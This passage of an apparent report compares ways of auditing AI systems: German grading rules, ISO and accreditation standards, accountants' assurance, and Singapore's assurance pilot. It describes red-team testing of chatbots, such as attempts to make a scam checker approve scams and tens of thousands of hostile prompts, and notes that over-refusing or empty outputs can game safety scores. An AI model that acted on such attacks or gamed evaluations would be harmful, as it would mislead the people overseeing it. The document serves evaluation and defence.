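The result also depends on the level at which the assessor compares grade and need. MISSION KI assessors now compare them for each criterion, but under an earlier description, still in the OECD entry, they did so once for each of the six values. Non-discrimination then included two more criteria, accessibility and stakeholder participation. If the triage aid earned an A on both, its average for the whole value would be (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.33, which rounds to an A, so it would pass under the earlier description but fail under the current one. The current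 version is better for patients, because an accessible interface doesn't help someone whose urgent message the system overlooked.

Even the rounding rule can be read in two ways. VDE SPEC 90012 calls for a "rounded average" but also for rounding "to the next integer". The natural reading is ordinary rounding, which turns 0.25 into 0. If "next" means "next higher", 0.25 becomes 1, and a single B would lower a whole criterion to a B. The triage aid would then fail three of its four criteria instead of one, and the optimiser two of its three. The document's written example rounds 0.5 to 1, which fits both readings.

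Hauschke and Hildebrandt have a way to keep an average from hiding weak grades. They mark some indicators as negative anchors, meaning conditions that a product has to meet at least partly. The worst grade on a negative anchor gives the whole criterion the worst grade. If the comparison of patient groups were a negative anchor, a D on it would give the whole criterion a D regardless of the other grades, but a C would still be averaged with them. A single A on a positive anchor can raise the whole criterion to an A. When a product has several parts, such as two data sets, only one of which is well documented, the lowest grade counts.

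Any rule for combining grades reflects a judgment about which strengths can make up for which weaknesses. *A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (2024) points out that a highly accurate application may reproduce the unfairness of the real-world data it learned from. Averaging accuracy and fairness would give that application a middling grade, and a reader could not tell it apart from one that was middling at both.

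### A French and a Singaporean alternative

LNE's certificate, in contrast, covers a company's development process rather than a single product. If the triage aid's developer held this certificate, it would still be relevant to the product's next version, whereas a MISSION KI result might lapse. But, as with other process audits, a surgery could not learn from it whether this product overlooks urgent messages.

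Resaro, an AI testing company, measures how a product performs in a particular use. It presented its AI Solutions Quality Index in Singapore in May 2026, in a report with the non-profit Partnership on AI. According to Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*, the index has separate quality indicators for each use case and rates each indicator on five levels, with no overall pass or fail. The joint report compares this with buying a car, where customers can look up crash-test ratings, fuel consumption and boot space without relying on the seller's claims.

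For the triage aid, such a profile might show level 4 for catching urgent messages and level 2 for performing equally well across patient groups. A surgery with many recent immigrants could reject the product because of the level 2 rating, while another might accept it. MISSION KI's report also shows how far a system meets the requirements, so readers can see what its verdict is based on, but the index leaves customers to decide which levels are acceptable. This suits a hospital group with its own data scientists better than a surgery with two doctors, who may just want to know whether the product is safe to use.

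Resaro also intends the index to be automatable, so that a company could repeat the tests regularly instead of relying on a one-time certificate. That would help with products that change every month. But five levels need four boundaries, and someone has to justify each one for each use case.

### How much expert agreement is worth

The German documents support their choice of criteria well. Experienced people considered what can go wrong with an AI system, and it is hard to think of a serious failure outside MISSION KI's six dimensions. Some of the detailed questions are also shrewd. For example, VDE SPEC 90012 asks whether the developer analysed the data for potential proxies, which are facts that stand in for a sensitive characteristic. At DUO, that question could have led someone to examine the distance between students and their parents long before journalists did.

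VDE SPEC 90012 cites the Fraunhofer catalogue, MISSION KI draws on both, and all three refer back to European work on trustworthy AI, so their agreement doesn't amount to three independent opinions. Of the 17 experts in VDE's project group, nine worked for BASF, Siemens or SAP. The rest came mostly from universities and research organisations, with one from TÜV Süd. None represented a patients' or consumers' association, and VDE's rules for such documents don't require every interested party to take part.

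Agreement on criteria also doesn't show that good grades predict good behaviour. Many grades are based on what a developer has done. VDE SPEC 90012 gives an A for handling failures to a system with redundancy, fallback mechanisms, alerts, protected logs and a secure way to fail and recover. A system with only fallback mechanisms and a basic alert gets an F. The grade depends on which safeguards exist, so a fallback that fails half the time counts as much as one that always works. Such grading assumes that good processes tend to produce good systems, an assumption Kim and colleagues acknowledged in their own rubric. The assumption is plausible but needs to be tested.

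Researchers could test the grades by rating a few hundred systems, waiting a year or two and checking whether those with As had caused fewer serious errors than those with Cs. For cars, researchers can compare crash-test ratings with injuries in real accidents. The German methods have no such record yet. People have tried them on real products, but a pilot with a handful of systems is far too small to show a difference in failure rates.

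Without this record, the thresholds are conventions. A high need requires an A, but an A might be much easier to earn on one criterion than on another. If a threshold is too low, harmful products pass, and if it is too high, small companies will spend money on paperwork that makes nobody safer, or ignore the standard, which is voluntary. Companies can also keep quiet about failing, so the reports that customers see will tend to be passes wherever the threshold is set.

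Two assessors may apply a method differently even if the people who wrote it agreed on it. In VDE SPEC 90012, the grade for monitoring depends partly on whether the developer monitors the system continuously, regularly or occasionally. One assessor might call a test every three months "regular" and another might call it "occasional". Inspection companies' own requirements can be even vaguer. TÜV Saarland Solutions' *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), a public list of requirements for a tested AI application, requires "suitable" development processes, monitoring of the "relevant" aspects of performance, and logs kept for an "appropriate" period. An experienced inspector may apply these words consistently, but an outsider who reads only the list can't tell what is enough to pass.

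MISSION KI's staff knew about this problem. At a workshop in November 2024, they proposed that standards contain requirements that software can read and test, with standardised test data and measuring tools. The slides, *SMART Standards für skalierbare KI-Prüfung* (2024) from DKE, Germany's standards body for electrical engineering, list unambiguous, measurable requirements as one of the challenges. They illustrate the general idea of a machine-readable standard with a rule that begins "If the temperature is above 50°C", a condition that a machine can check much more easily than whether something is "suitable".

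Precise requirements would make grades more consistent and let companies rerun the tests whenever they retrain a model, but the tests could still measure the wrong thing. For example, auditors who use a script that compares missed urgent messages by age and sex will all get the same result, and they will all overlook patients who write in their second language.

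## Standards and accreditation for the auditors

A written method leaves many decisions to the auditor, so buyers also need a way to assess the auditor. Many older industries rely on accreditation for this. A national body inspects the auditor, and its counterparts from other countries inspect the national body. Since 2024, accreditation bodies have been extending this system to AI.

### The chain of checking

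Suppose that the company behind the triage aid has ten employees and wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its customers would then rely on three layers of checks:

| Who gets checked | Who checks | Main standards |
|---|---|---|
| The company | A certification body, such as BSI | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| The certification body | A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK or DAkkS in Germany | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 |
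| The accreditation body | Accreditation bodies from other countries | ISO/IEC 17011 |

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of every kind of management system. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems.

The peer reviews in the last row let countries accept each other's certificates. The association behind them, Global Accreditation Cooperation, was formed on 1 January 2026 when two older associations merged (Singapore Accreditation Council, 2026). Kuch and Kirmes, who both work at DAkkS, explain in *AI Certification* that the system supports trade by sparing companies a new assessment in every country. This requires auditors everywhere to follow the same procedures, and most of the rules concern procedures.

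India's accreditation body, NABCB, publishes the form it uses to check a certifier's paperwork. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) lists the clauses of both standards. The certifier writes down which of its documents covers each clause, and the assessors enter "yes" or "no" and add comments. Accreditors also watch auditors at work and return for regular checks.

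Accreditation bodies began approving AI certifiers before ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for those certifiers, was published. Sensiba, an American audit firm, says that ANAB, a US accreditation body, granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in September 2024, ten months before the standard's publication. IAF (2025) reported that Canada's accreditor approved its first certifier under a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 and then moved it to the final version. UKAS accredited its first certifier, BSI, in November 2025. A customer looking at an older certificate should therefore ask which rules the certifier had to meet at the time.

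When ISO/IEC 42006 was published, BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked audit providers. The warning is fair, since in most places anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. But BSI has a stake in the standard, because it sells certificates and, as the UK's national standards body, convened the British experts who helped write the standard.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands

Before the audit, the company making the triage aid must build the management system that ISO/IEC 42001 describes. It sets an AI policy, assesses risks, chooses controls to reduce them and lists those controls in a "statement of applicability". In the first stage of the audit, the auditors judge from the documents whether the company is ready. In the second, they check how the management system works in practice.

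ISO/IEC 42006 requires each of these auditors to have university-level education or training, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training. Each also needs recent experience auditing management systems, either ten days or three audits. The team as a whole must know about machine learning, bias and the client's industry.

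A year of work "related to AI systems" could range from training models to buying software. Team leaders normally need experience from ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but because few people had any, information-security audits can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication. This is a reasonable way to start a new profession, but someone leading an AI audit in 2027 may have learned the job mostly from information-security audits.

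The standard also has a binding annex on audit time. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives a table, which it attributes to the standard, that lists 6.5 auditor days for a client with up to ten people working on AI in several roles and 17.5 days for one with 126 to 175. A company with 15 times as many people thus gets less than three times as much audit time. These are starting figures, and the certifier must also consider the client's complexity and the risks of its products.

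Two auditors would use 6.5 auditor-days in just over three days at the company. In that time they could read the main policies and interview most of the ten employees, but they could not collect thousands of patient messages, have clinicians label them and test the triage aid, and the standard doesn't require them to.

The rules on impartiality are stricter. Certifiers may not advise their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and they may not carry out a client's internal audits under another name. They may point out room for improvement but not recommend a specific solution. They may not outsource the audit, and someone other than the auditors must decide whether to grant the certificate. A firm that followed these rules could not help a client pass and then certify it, though it could still depend on the client's fee.

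The client must state in advance what it will withhold, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't audit the system adequately without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants suitable access. This rule serves the same purpose as the "inadequate access" rating that Kim and colleagues use.

A company can be certified while it still has known problems. It must correct any major failure to meet the standard before certification, but for a minor one the certifier only has to accept a plan to correct it. The audit report goes to the company and is normally confidential, so customers usually don't see which problems were found. The certificate must state that it doesn't authorise the company to label products, processes or services. The triage aid's maker could put the certificate on its website, but it couldn't put a certification mark on the triage aid.

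### What it leaves out

ISO/IEC 42006 does not require a certifier to measure how often its verdicts are right. None of the clauses that NABCB reproduces contains this requirement, and the annexes, according to ISO's contents list, cover audit time, examples of how to calculate it and a template for the certificate.

The closest requirement is a duty to monitor auditors by watching them on site, reading their reports and collecting feedback from clients or the market. This can catch careless or rude auditors, but it's a poor way to catch those who are too lenient, because a client who passes easily has little reason to complain.

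According to Genorma's *ISO/IEC DIS 42006*, the draft standard promised "comparability and reproducibility of certificates". Shared rules on training and audit time probably make auditors more alike. But no clause requires two teams to audit the same company to check whether they agree, so the promise assumes that similar procedures lead to similar verdicts.

ISO/IEC 42006 also does little to ensure that a company with good processes makes good products. Auditors must check that the company has identified the controls it needs. A good auditor might ask during that check about patients who write in their second language, but the standard does not require it.

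### How laboratories show that their results are right

Testing laboratories work under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which deals much more directly with accuracy. Under this standard, a laboratory that measures lead in drinking water must show that its method works, for instance by measuring samples with a known amount of lead (method validation). It must work out how far its result could be from the true value (measurement uncertainty). Where suitable comparisons exist, it also measures the same samples as other laboratories, and an organiser checks for results that differ unusually from the rest. If it declares the water safe or unsafe, it must have a documented rule that accounts for the risk of being wrong.

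The same approach would change an audit of the triage aid. Suppose the limit for missed urgent messages is 7%, and a laboratory tests the tool on 200 urgent messages and finds that it misses 10. The measured rate of 5% is below the limit, but with so few messages the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7% to 9.0%, so the true rate could easily be above 7%. With 2,000 messages and 100 misses, the interval narrows to about 4.1% to 6.0%, and the laboratory has good grounds for passing the tool.

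This calculation accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the test messages resemble those at real surgeries and that the clinicians labelled them correctly. If either assumption is wrong, the resulting error could be larger than the error from the small sample, so a laboratory would need to check both when validating its method.

Kuch and Kirmes argue that the procedures for certifying AI are largely in place but much of the technical content is missing. A laboratory that tests a dataset for bias needs an agreed metric, a threshold and a standard test method. It may also need shared reference data, possibly synthetic, to check its tools against. Without these, two competent laboratories can measure different things and both call the result "bias".

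They conclude that for complex models such as deep neural networks, certifying management systems is the only "trust anchor" available. This is too strong, because a laboratory can measure how often a neural network misses urgent messages without understanding how the network works. Their argument is stronger for situations that the laboratory's test didn't cover, where good monitoring by the company may be the only thing that limits the damage. A management audit can check whether the company does any monitoring.

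### What exists for AI in late 2026

Kuch and Kirmes match each thing being assessed to a standard for its assessors. The right-hand column shows how far practice had developed by late 2026.

| What gets assessed | Standard for the assessor | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A company's management of AI | ISO/IEC 17021-1 with ISO/IEC 42006 | In regular use |
| A dataset or model, by testing | ISO/IEC 17025 | Accreditation exists in narrow fields, but many agreed measures and reference datasets are missing |
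| A dataset or model, by inspection | ISO/IEC 17020 | Early accreditations |
| A whole AI system, by certification | ISO/IEC 17065 | The general rules exist, but schemes for particular kinds of AI are still scarce |

Biometrics is the most advanced of the narrow fields. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* reports that France's accreditation body accredited CLR Labs, which says it is the first biometrics laboratory to receive ISO 17025 accreditation from a European body. Errors are easier to define in biometrics than in most AI, because two fingerprints either come from the same person or they don't, while no such fact settles whether a chatbot's answer was fair. For AI systems in general, there seems to be no regular comparison between laboratories like the one for drinking water.

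In June 2026, ANAB accredited its first inspection programme for the safety of physical AI, such as robots. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) presents this as progress for independent assurance. However, the laboratory belongs to NVIDIA and serves companies that build their systems with NVIDIA's Halos products. It may be very competent, but NVIDIA gains when those systems reach the market. ISO/IEC 17020 allows inspection bodies with different degrees of independence, so a buyer should ask how independent this laboratory is.

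Singapore is trying a more direct approach with the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a scheme for firms that test generative AI applications. The government announced it in May 2026 and planned to open it by the third quarter. Assessors compare a firm's claimed testing services with published guidelines and review its track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The foundation says it doesn't guarantee the safety of any system the firm tests. Accreditation would be more informative if applicants had to test a system whose faults the assessors already knew, but the published criteria don't mention this.

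Another standard, ISO/IEC 42007, will give guidance on designing certification schemes for AI systems. The public could comment on the draft until 3 November 2026 (DIN, *ISO/IEC DIS 42007*, 2026). The standard's title includes the words "high-level framework", so it's unlikely to supply the missing measures and thresholds.

### The European standards for the AI Act

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards meant to turn the AI Act's legal requirements into technical ones. The European Commission reviews each standard and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this listing gives a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

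Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. It is the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, and it also concerns procedure, since it covers the provider's quality management. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't bring the same legal benefit.

Other standards are further behind. A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 publications from the responsible committee and 35 in development. The 18 include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, so a provider can use fewer than 18. The cybersecurity standard went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the planned publication date.

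In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) responded to the delays by allowing certain late standards to skip the final vote if the earlier consultation went well. Any comments from that consultation then have to wait for the next version. This saves months, but a standard may be published with a bad threshold that an expert spotted during the consultation.

The public can see little of how these choices are made. The European Ombudsman has asked the European Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026). Thresholds determine who passes an audit, and outsiders can challenge a threshold only if they know why the committee chose it.

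### The accountants' standard

Accountants can audit AI under their own international standard, ISAE 3000, which covers assurance on anything other than past financial information. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) argues that the standard suits AI well. Brown founded BABL AI, which sells audits and trains auditors, and his company lobbied for the EU to use the standard in its audits of online platforms.

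ISAE 3000 separates five roles. For the triage aid, the developer could be responsible for the tool, a testing firm could measure its error rate, a hospital group could commission the audit, an accountant could give the opinion, and surgeries could rely on it. One organisation may hold several of these roles, but the accountant must be independent of the developer.

The audit criteria have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The tool is fair" does not meet these requirements, but "The tool misses urgent messages from second-language patients at most two percentage points more often than those from other patients" could, if someone can justify the two-point limit.

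Five common ways of gathering evidence in this kind of work would apply to the triage aid as follows:

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the developer's staff how they decide which messages are urgent |
| Observation | Watch a receptionist deal with flagged messages |
| Inspection | Read test records and complaints |
| Reperformance | Run the developer's test again and compare the results |
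| Analytical procedures | Look for odd figures, such as a surgery with almost no urgent messages |

Reperformance is the most useful of these for checking a developer's numbers, though it also repeats any gap in the original test.

An auditor can give two levels of assurance, reasonable or limited. Reasonable assurance ends in a positive opinion, for example that the developer's stated error rate is correct in all important respects. Limited assurance requires less work and ends in a negative statement that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest the figure is seriously wrong. The negative statement is easy to misread, because an auditor who checked very little would also have found nothing.

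Neither level of assurance specifies how many times a firm must run the tool, so two firms could both give reasonable assurance, one after 500 runs and the other after 50,000. Brown acknowledges that nobody has settled how many outputs make a sufficient sample when an AI system can answer the same question differently each time. He also thinks the main obstacle is a lack of suitable criteria, so a firm often has to write its own for each engagement. Customers would benefit from reading those criteria before the opinion.

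### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The standard has more than 50 controls covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

AIUC-1 certification includes attacks on the product itself, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. Schellman, the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor, says the agent is put through thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests every quarter. Schellman does the audit, and AIUC does the technical evaluation. An auditor reviews the company's operational, legal and technical controls once a year. Certified companies listed in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry can display an AIUC-1 trustmark for their agents, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certification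 provides no mark for products.

In 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' association, announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2. In a SOC 2 examination, which many business customers already ask for, an accountant reports on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, matters such as privacy. The pairing adds tests of an agent's behaviour, which are a different kind of evidence from a report on controls.

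Retesting every quarter should help, because agents change quickly. Suppose that a serious fault appears at a random moment, each test has the same chance d of finding it, and results are independent. If tests are T months apart, the average wait until discovery is

T(1/d − 1/2).

With d at 70%, this comes to about 11 months for yearly tests and just under 3 for quarterly ones. But these figures depend heavily on the independence assumption. The detection rate can't be inferred from the number of scenarios, however large, because if none of them tests the faulty behaviour, d is zero and the agent will pass every quarter. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, reports that AIUC updates the standard quarterly to reflect new research and incidents, which should reduce the problem.

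AIUC both writes the standard and runs the technical tests, roles that the ISO system keeps separate. "Accredited" here means that the scheme itself has approved the auditor, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a national accreditation body has done so.

### Whether to build on accreditation

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the commercial case for using existing standards and accreditation. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and has a stake in AIUC-1's success. She mainly objects that the White House accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and outside review of the auditors' work.

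Brown reaches a similar view from the accounting side. He argues that the profession already has rules on independence, evidence and reports, and that people who reinvent them will waste time and probably end up with weaker ones. He would rather they spent the effort on criteria and technical methods.

Both stand to gain from rules that their firms already meet, but they are still mostly right about independence and conflicts of interest. The ban on advising certification clients, for example, addresses a temptation that all auditors face, and people writing a new scheme would need years to find the loopholes that "no renaming" clauses already close.

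The objection is that this kind of accreditation certifies an auditor's procedures, not the accuracy of its findings. An accredited auditor has the right training, spends the prescribed number of days and keeps proper records, but customers can't tell from this whether the auditor would notice a dangerous fault. Brown himself grants that a management audit won't catch a biased hiring tool. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. This could happen if, for example, a company received a respected certificate after auditors missed serious faults.

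This objection doesn't apply to all accreditation. Under ISO/IEC 17025, accreditors already check whether a laboratory's results agree with known values and with other laboratories' results. They could test AI certifiers in a similar way, for instance by giving several of them the same company records with a few serious gaps hidden in them and publishing how many gaps each one found. The test would take days of auditors' time and some certifiers would do badly, so they're unlikely to take part unless accreditors or large customers insist.

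## What pilot projects have tested

Since 2025, governments and researchers have tested AI audits on systems that organisations use or are developing. These pilots show how auditors cope with little test data and only a few weeks to work. Most were not designed to check whether the auditors' findings were right.

### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

The best-documented pilot took place in Singapore from February to May 2025. A government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), ran it with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. They brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including France, Germany, Switzerland and the UK.

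According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), each application in the pilot had to be live or meant to go live, and an outside firm had to test the application itself, not just the language model inside it. Reviews of a company's processes did not count. Twelve of the applications served the organisations' own staff, and five served customers or the public.

The organisers wanted to know how testers choose risks, build tests and deal with obstacles, and did not ask to see the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, but it also means the pilot produced no figures on how many applications did badly.

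### An investment assistant

QuantPi, a German testing firm, examined an AI assistant that the company Unique sells to banks. Bank staff ask it about stocks, and it searches fact sheets and drafts recommendations for the bank's clients. Unique already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so the pilot could cover what a management audit leaves out.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Unique x QuantPi* (2025) describes five measures, two for the assistant's answers and three for a document search tool. The right-hand column of the table below follows from the measures' definitions, not from QuantPi's results.

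| Measure | What it measures | A failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | How close the answer's overall meaning is to a reference answer | One wrong figure in an otherwise similar answer |
| Faithfulness | The share of the answer's claims that the retrieved documents support | A document that is out of date |
| Word overlap | How many words of the reference answer appear in the best-matching passage | A passage that uses the same words to say the opposite |
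| Mean reciprocal rank | How near the top of the results the first relevant passage appears | Missing passages further down |
| Lenient retrieval accuracy | Whether any of the ten retrieved passages is relevant | Nine irrelevant passages above the relevant one |

Two measures can give very different impressions of the same search tool. Suppose the highest-ranked relevant passage comes first for one question, second for another and fourth for a third. The mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 0.58, while lenient retrieval accuracy is 100%. QuantPi concluded after the assessment that word overlap was the best measure for the search tool, partly because the test data was synthetic and might have quality problems. That reason is plausible, but an auditor who chooses the main measure after seeing the scores could choose a flattering one.

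The test used about 100 real, anonymised samples and 100 altered ones, for example with typos added. It took 76 hours of work, including four from subject experts, and $3.60 in model costs. QuantPi and Unique acknowledge that the sample was too small for the results to generalise, and splitting it by features such as question difficulty and subject made each group even smaller. They also had no comparable application to help them judge whether a score of 0.4 was good or bad.

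Unique had also listed uneven advice for different groups of customers as a risk. The pilot did not test this, and the two companies note that rules against collecting data such as ethnicity prevent such tests. DUO's first investigators had faced a similar problem.

### A scam checker

CheckMate is a volunteer-run service that lets people forward suspicious messages on WhatsApp and receive an AI-written assessment. Advai, a British testing firm, tried to make CheckMate approve scams, produce harmful content or stop responding.

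Advai began with 450 prompts from public and internal collections. Its experts then wrote 386 more, and language models produced 380 variations on human-written attacks. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025), the ready-made collections were useful at first but were a poor indicator of overall robustness. General collections of attacks aren't designed for scammers' messages, which have to fool the AI and still convince the recipient.

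Advai spent 137 hours on the work, 115 of them on human evaluation. The case study calls CheckMate "resilient" to a variety of attacks and credits its design, which checks inputs and outputs separately and doesn't allow back-and-forth conversation. But it gives no failure rates, so readers can't tell whether an attack succeeded once in 400 attempts or 40 times. Advai and CheckMate do have a reason to be cautious about what they publish, because too much detail about the system would help attackers.

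### An airport chatbot

Two testers examined AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot. One of them, PRISM Eval from Paris, sent it about 27,000 hostile prompts in six categories, including hate and illegal activities. A language model scored each reply from −2 (complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information). Only scores of 3 or more counted as failures, so a reply that scored 2 passed, even though the middle of the scale is 1.

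Guardrails AI, an American firm, simulated about 100 ordinary-looking conversations on each topic. It checked for invented facts, toxic language and refusals to answer questions the chatbot had the information to answer. A chatbot that refuses everything would do very well on PRISM Eval's test and very badly on the refusal check, so the two firms' tests complemented each other. But because the firms largely tested different risks in different ways, their work can't show whether two auditors would agree.

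PRISM Eval had no accepted standard for how robust a public chatbot should be. The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) explains that the firm reported the average number of steps needed to get a bad answer, and the airport judged the results against its own expectations. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with bare language models, but warned that a chatbot with its own filters and documents is considerably different.

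| Application | Tester | Size of test | Tester's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment assistant | QuantPi | 200 samples | 60 hours |
| Scam checker | Advai | 1,216 different prompts | 137 hours |
| Airport chatbot | PRISM Eval | About 27,000 prompts | About 50 hours |
| Airport chatbot | Guardrails AI | About 100 conversations per topic | Not published |

The number of prompts is a poor guide to how much thought went into a test. PRISM Eval's software produced more than 20 times as many prompts as Advai used, in less than half the time. Automation is good at finding many variations of a known attack, while Advai's experts could work out what a scammer would want from this service.

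### What the testers learned

Each organisation decided which risks mattered most for its own application, and the testers had time to examine only some of them. Some organisations narrowed down a long list of risks, while others started with what worried the people who ran or used the system. The second approach is faster, but a company may later have to explain why it left out a risk. In both cases the audited organisation influences the verdict before testing starts, as it does in MISSION KI's protection needs analysis.

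The rule about testing the whole application was also hard to follow. The AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Management Institution x LatticeFlow AI* (2025) discloses that, at an unnamed wealth manager, LatticeFlow AI mostly tested the underlying language model and used its own data, because privacy rules kept it from seeing the client's prompts and documents. This is a serious limitation, since another tester in the pilot, Resaro, found that the surrounding system can change the result. In its *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, the same model could pass or fail tests for invented facts depending on its instructions and the subject.

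Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Ready-made test sets rarely fitted the application, and LatticeFlow AI found serious flaws in many public ones. Experts had to add new labels to hospital records before Softserve, another tester, could use the records in automated tests.

Most testers used only a few hundred test cases. If 300 randomly chosen cases produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an assistant that answers 10,000 questions a month would give about 100 bad answers.

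Rare failures take far more tests to catch than common ones. If a failure occurs 0.01% of the time, testers need about 92,000 random prompts for a 99.99% chance of seeing it at least once. In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's main report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI mistakenly puts the number at about 10,000, which would give only a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000). The correction strengthens his main argument that testers should look for likely failures instead of relying on sheer numbers.

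Thirteen or fourteen of the 17 tests used a language model to judge replies (the report's text and table give different counts). People can't read tens of thousands of replies, so testers had little choice. But even a fairly good judge can distort the results when failures are rare. Suppose 2% of replies are bad, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the good ones. The measured failure rate will be 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged replies will be fine.

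Guardrails AI adjusted its judges three or four times until their decisions matched criteria it had discussed with the airport, then had its staff check a sample. This is sensible, but a judge tuned to a client's expectations may miss the same problems the client does. Language models also tend to rate their own answers more highly, a bias LatticeFlow AI tried to control for. PwC, which tested two banks' applications, warns of a similar bias but says it hasn't seen it in its own assessments.

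Even a standard measure such as "faithfulness" can be ambiguous. It can mean that the source documents support a claim or merely that they don't contradict it. If an assistant says a fund has low fees and the documents never mention fees, the claim is faithful only under the second definition.

**Involving human experts.** At Changi General Hospital, the application summarised patients' medical reports and recommended follow-up checks. A standard score might weight every fact in a summary equally, but a doctor knows that omitting the number of polyps from a colonoscopy report can make the summary useless. Averaging across facts hides such serious failures, as it can in the German grading schemes.

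Softserve also checked the intermediate steps in the hospital's system. It compared the facts the AI extracted with a doctor's version, then ran those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see which recommendation should follow. If the final advice is wrong, these checks show whether the AI misread the report or misapplied the guideline. They also use ordinary code, which reduces the need for an AI judge.

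The organisers found that companies underestimated how much time experts would have to spend. In QuantPi's test, for example, four hours of expert time had to cover both reference answers and manual review.

### What followed in Singapore

Participants asked for common standards, accreditation and better automation. The AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* lists "same system, two testers = same outcome" as one of their goals. Singapore's accreditation programme for testers responds to some of these requests, but its published criteria don't require two testers to examine the same system.

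The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, started on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports a total of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. The latest 13 pairs worked on systems such as a hiring agent, a chatbot that gives junior doctors clinical guidance and a chatbot that offers children early emotional support.

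The Sandbox also keeps test results confidential. Under the rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), each application should add to what the organisers know, for example by covering an untested industry or type of risk. This is a good way to learn about many kinds of AI, but it gives a second team little chance to repeat an earlier test.

Two later assessments come close to second opinions. AIDX tested a customer-service chatbot from Fourtitude in the pilot, and Dynamo AI tested a customer-support chatbot from the same company in 2026. LatticeFlow AI's *Unique AI Investment Insights Agent* appears to cover the assistant that QuantPi examined. But LatticeFlow AI assessed it against guidance from the Swiss financial regulator, so any difference from QuantPi's findings could come from the criteria.

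One of the 2026 tests was much more thorough than QuantPi's. AIDX spent 29 days testing a tool from ST Engineering that analyses news and possible misinformation, and ST Engineering spent another 18. Human reviewers checked every output that an AI judge had graded. But AIDX had only black-box access, so it couldn't always tell which part of the tool was responsible when the tool refused or returned nothing.

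The main score in this test, described in the AI Verify Foundation's case study *AGILTrust*, was the percentage of test cases that triggered none of the defined risks. Under that definition, a tool that returned nothing could score well. The case study recognises the general problem and recommends that testers also check whether safeguards disrupt the tool's work.

### The Carnegie Mellon trials

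The Singapore pilot tested what applications do. At Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, Kim and colleagues wanted to assess how people build a system as well as what it does. Their method has four components:

- a matrix that shows who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life
- interview questions for each role, from leaders to affected communities
- the rubric for grading processes and outcomes
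- a template for the final report

They first tried it on a tool for tagging business documents at a private firm with more than 1,000 employees, where they interviewed four people. The interviews helped them write the rubric, which they then applied to the same tool. This revealed gaps in the interview questions, which they revised before starting on the public agency's housing tool. Because the first trial helped shape the rubric and the questions, the housing tool provided a somewhat fairer test.

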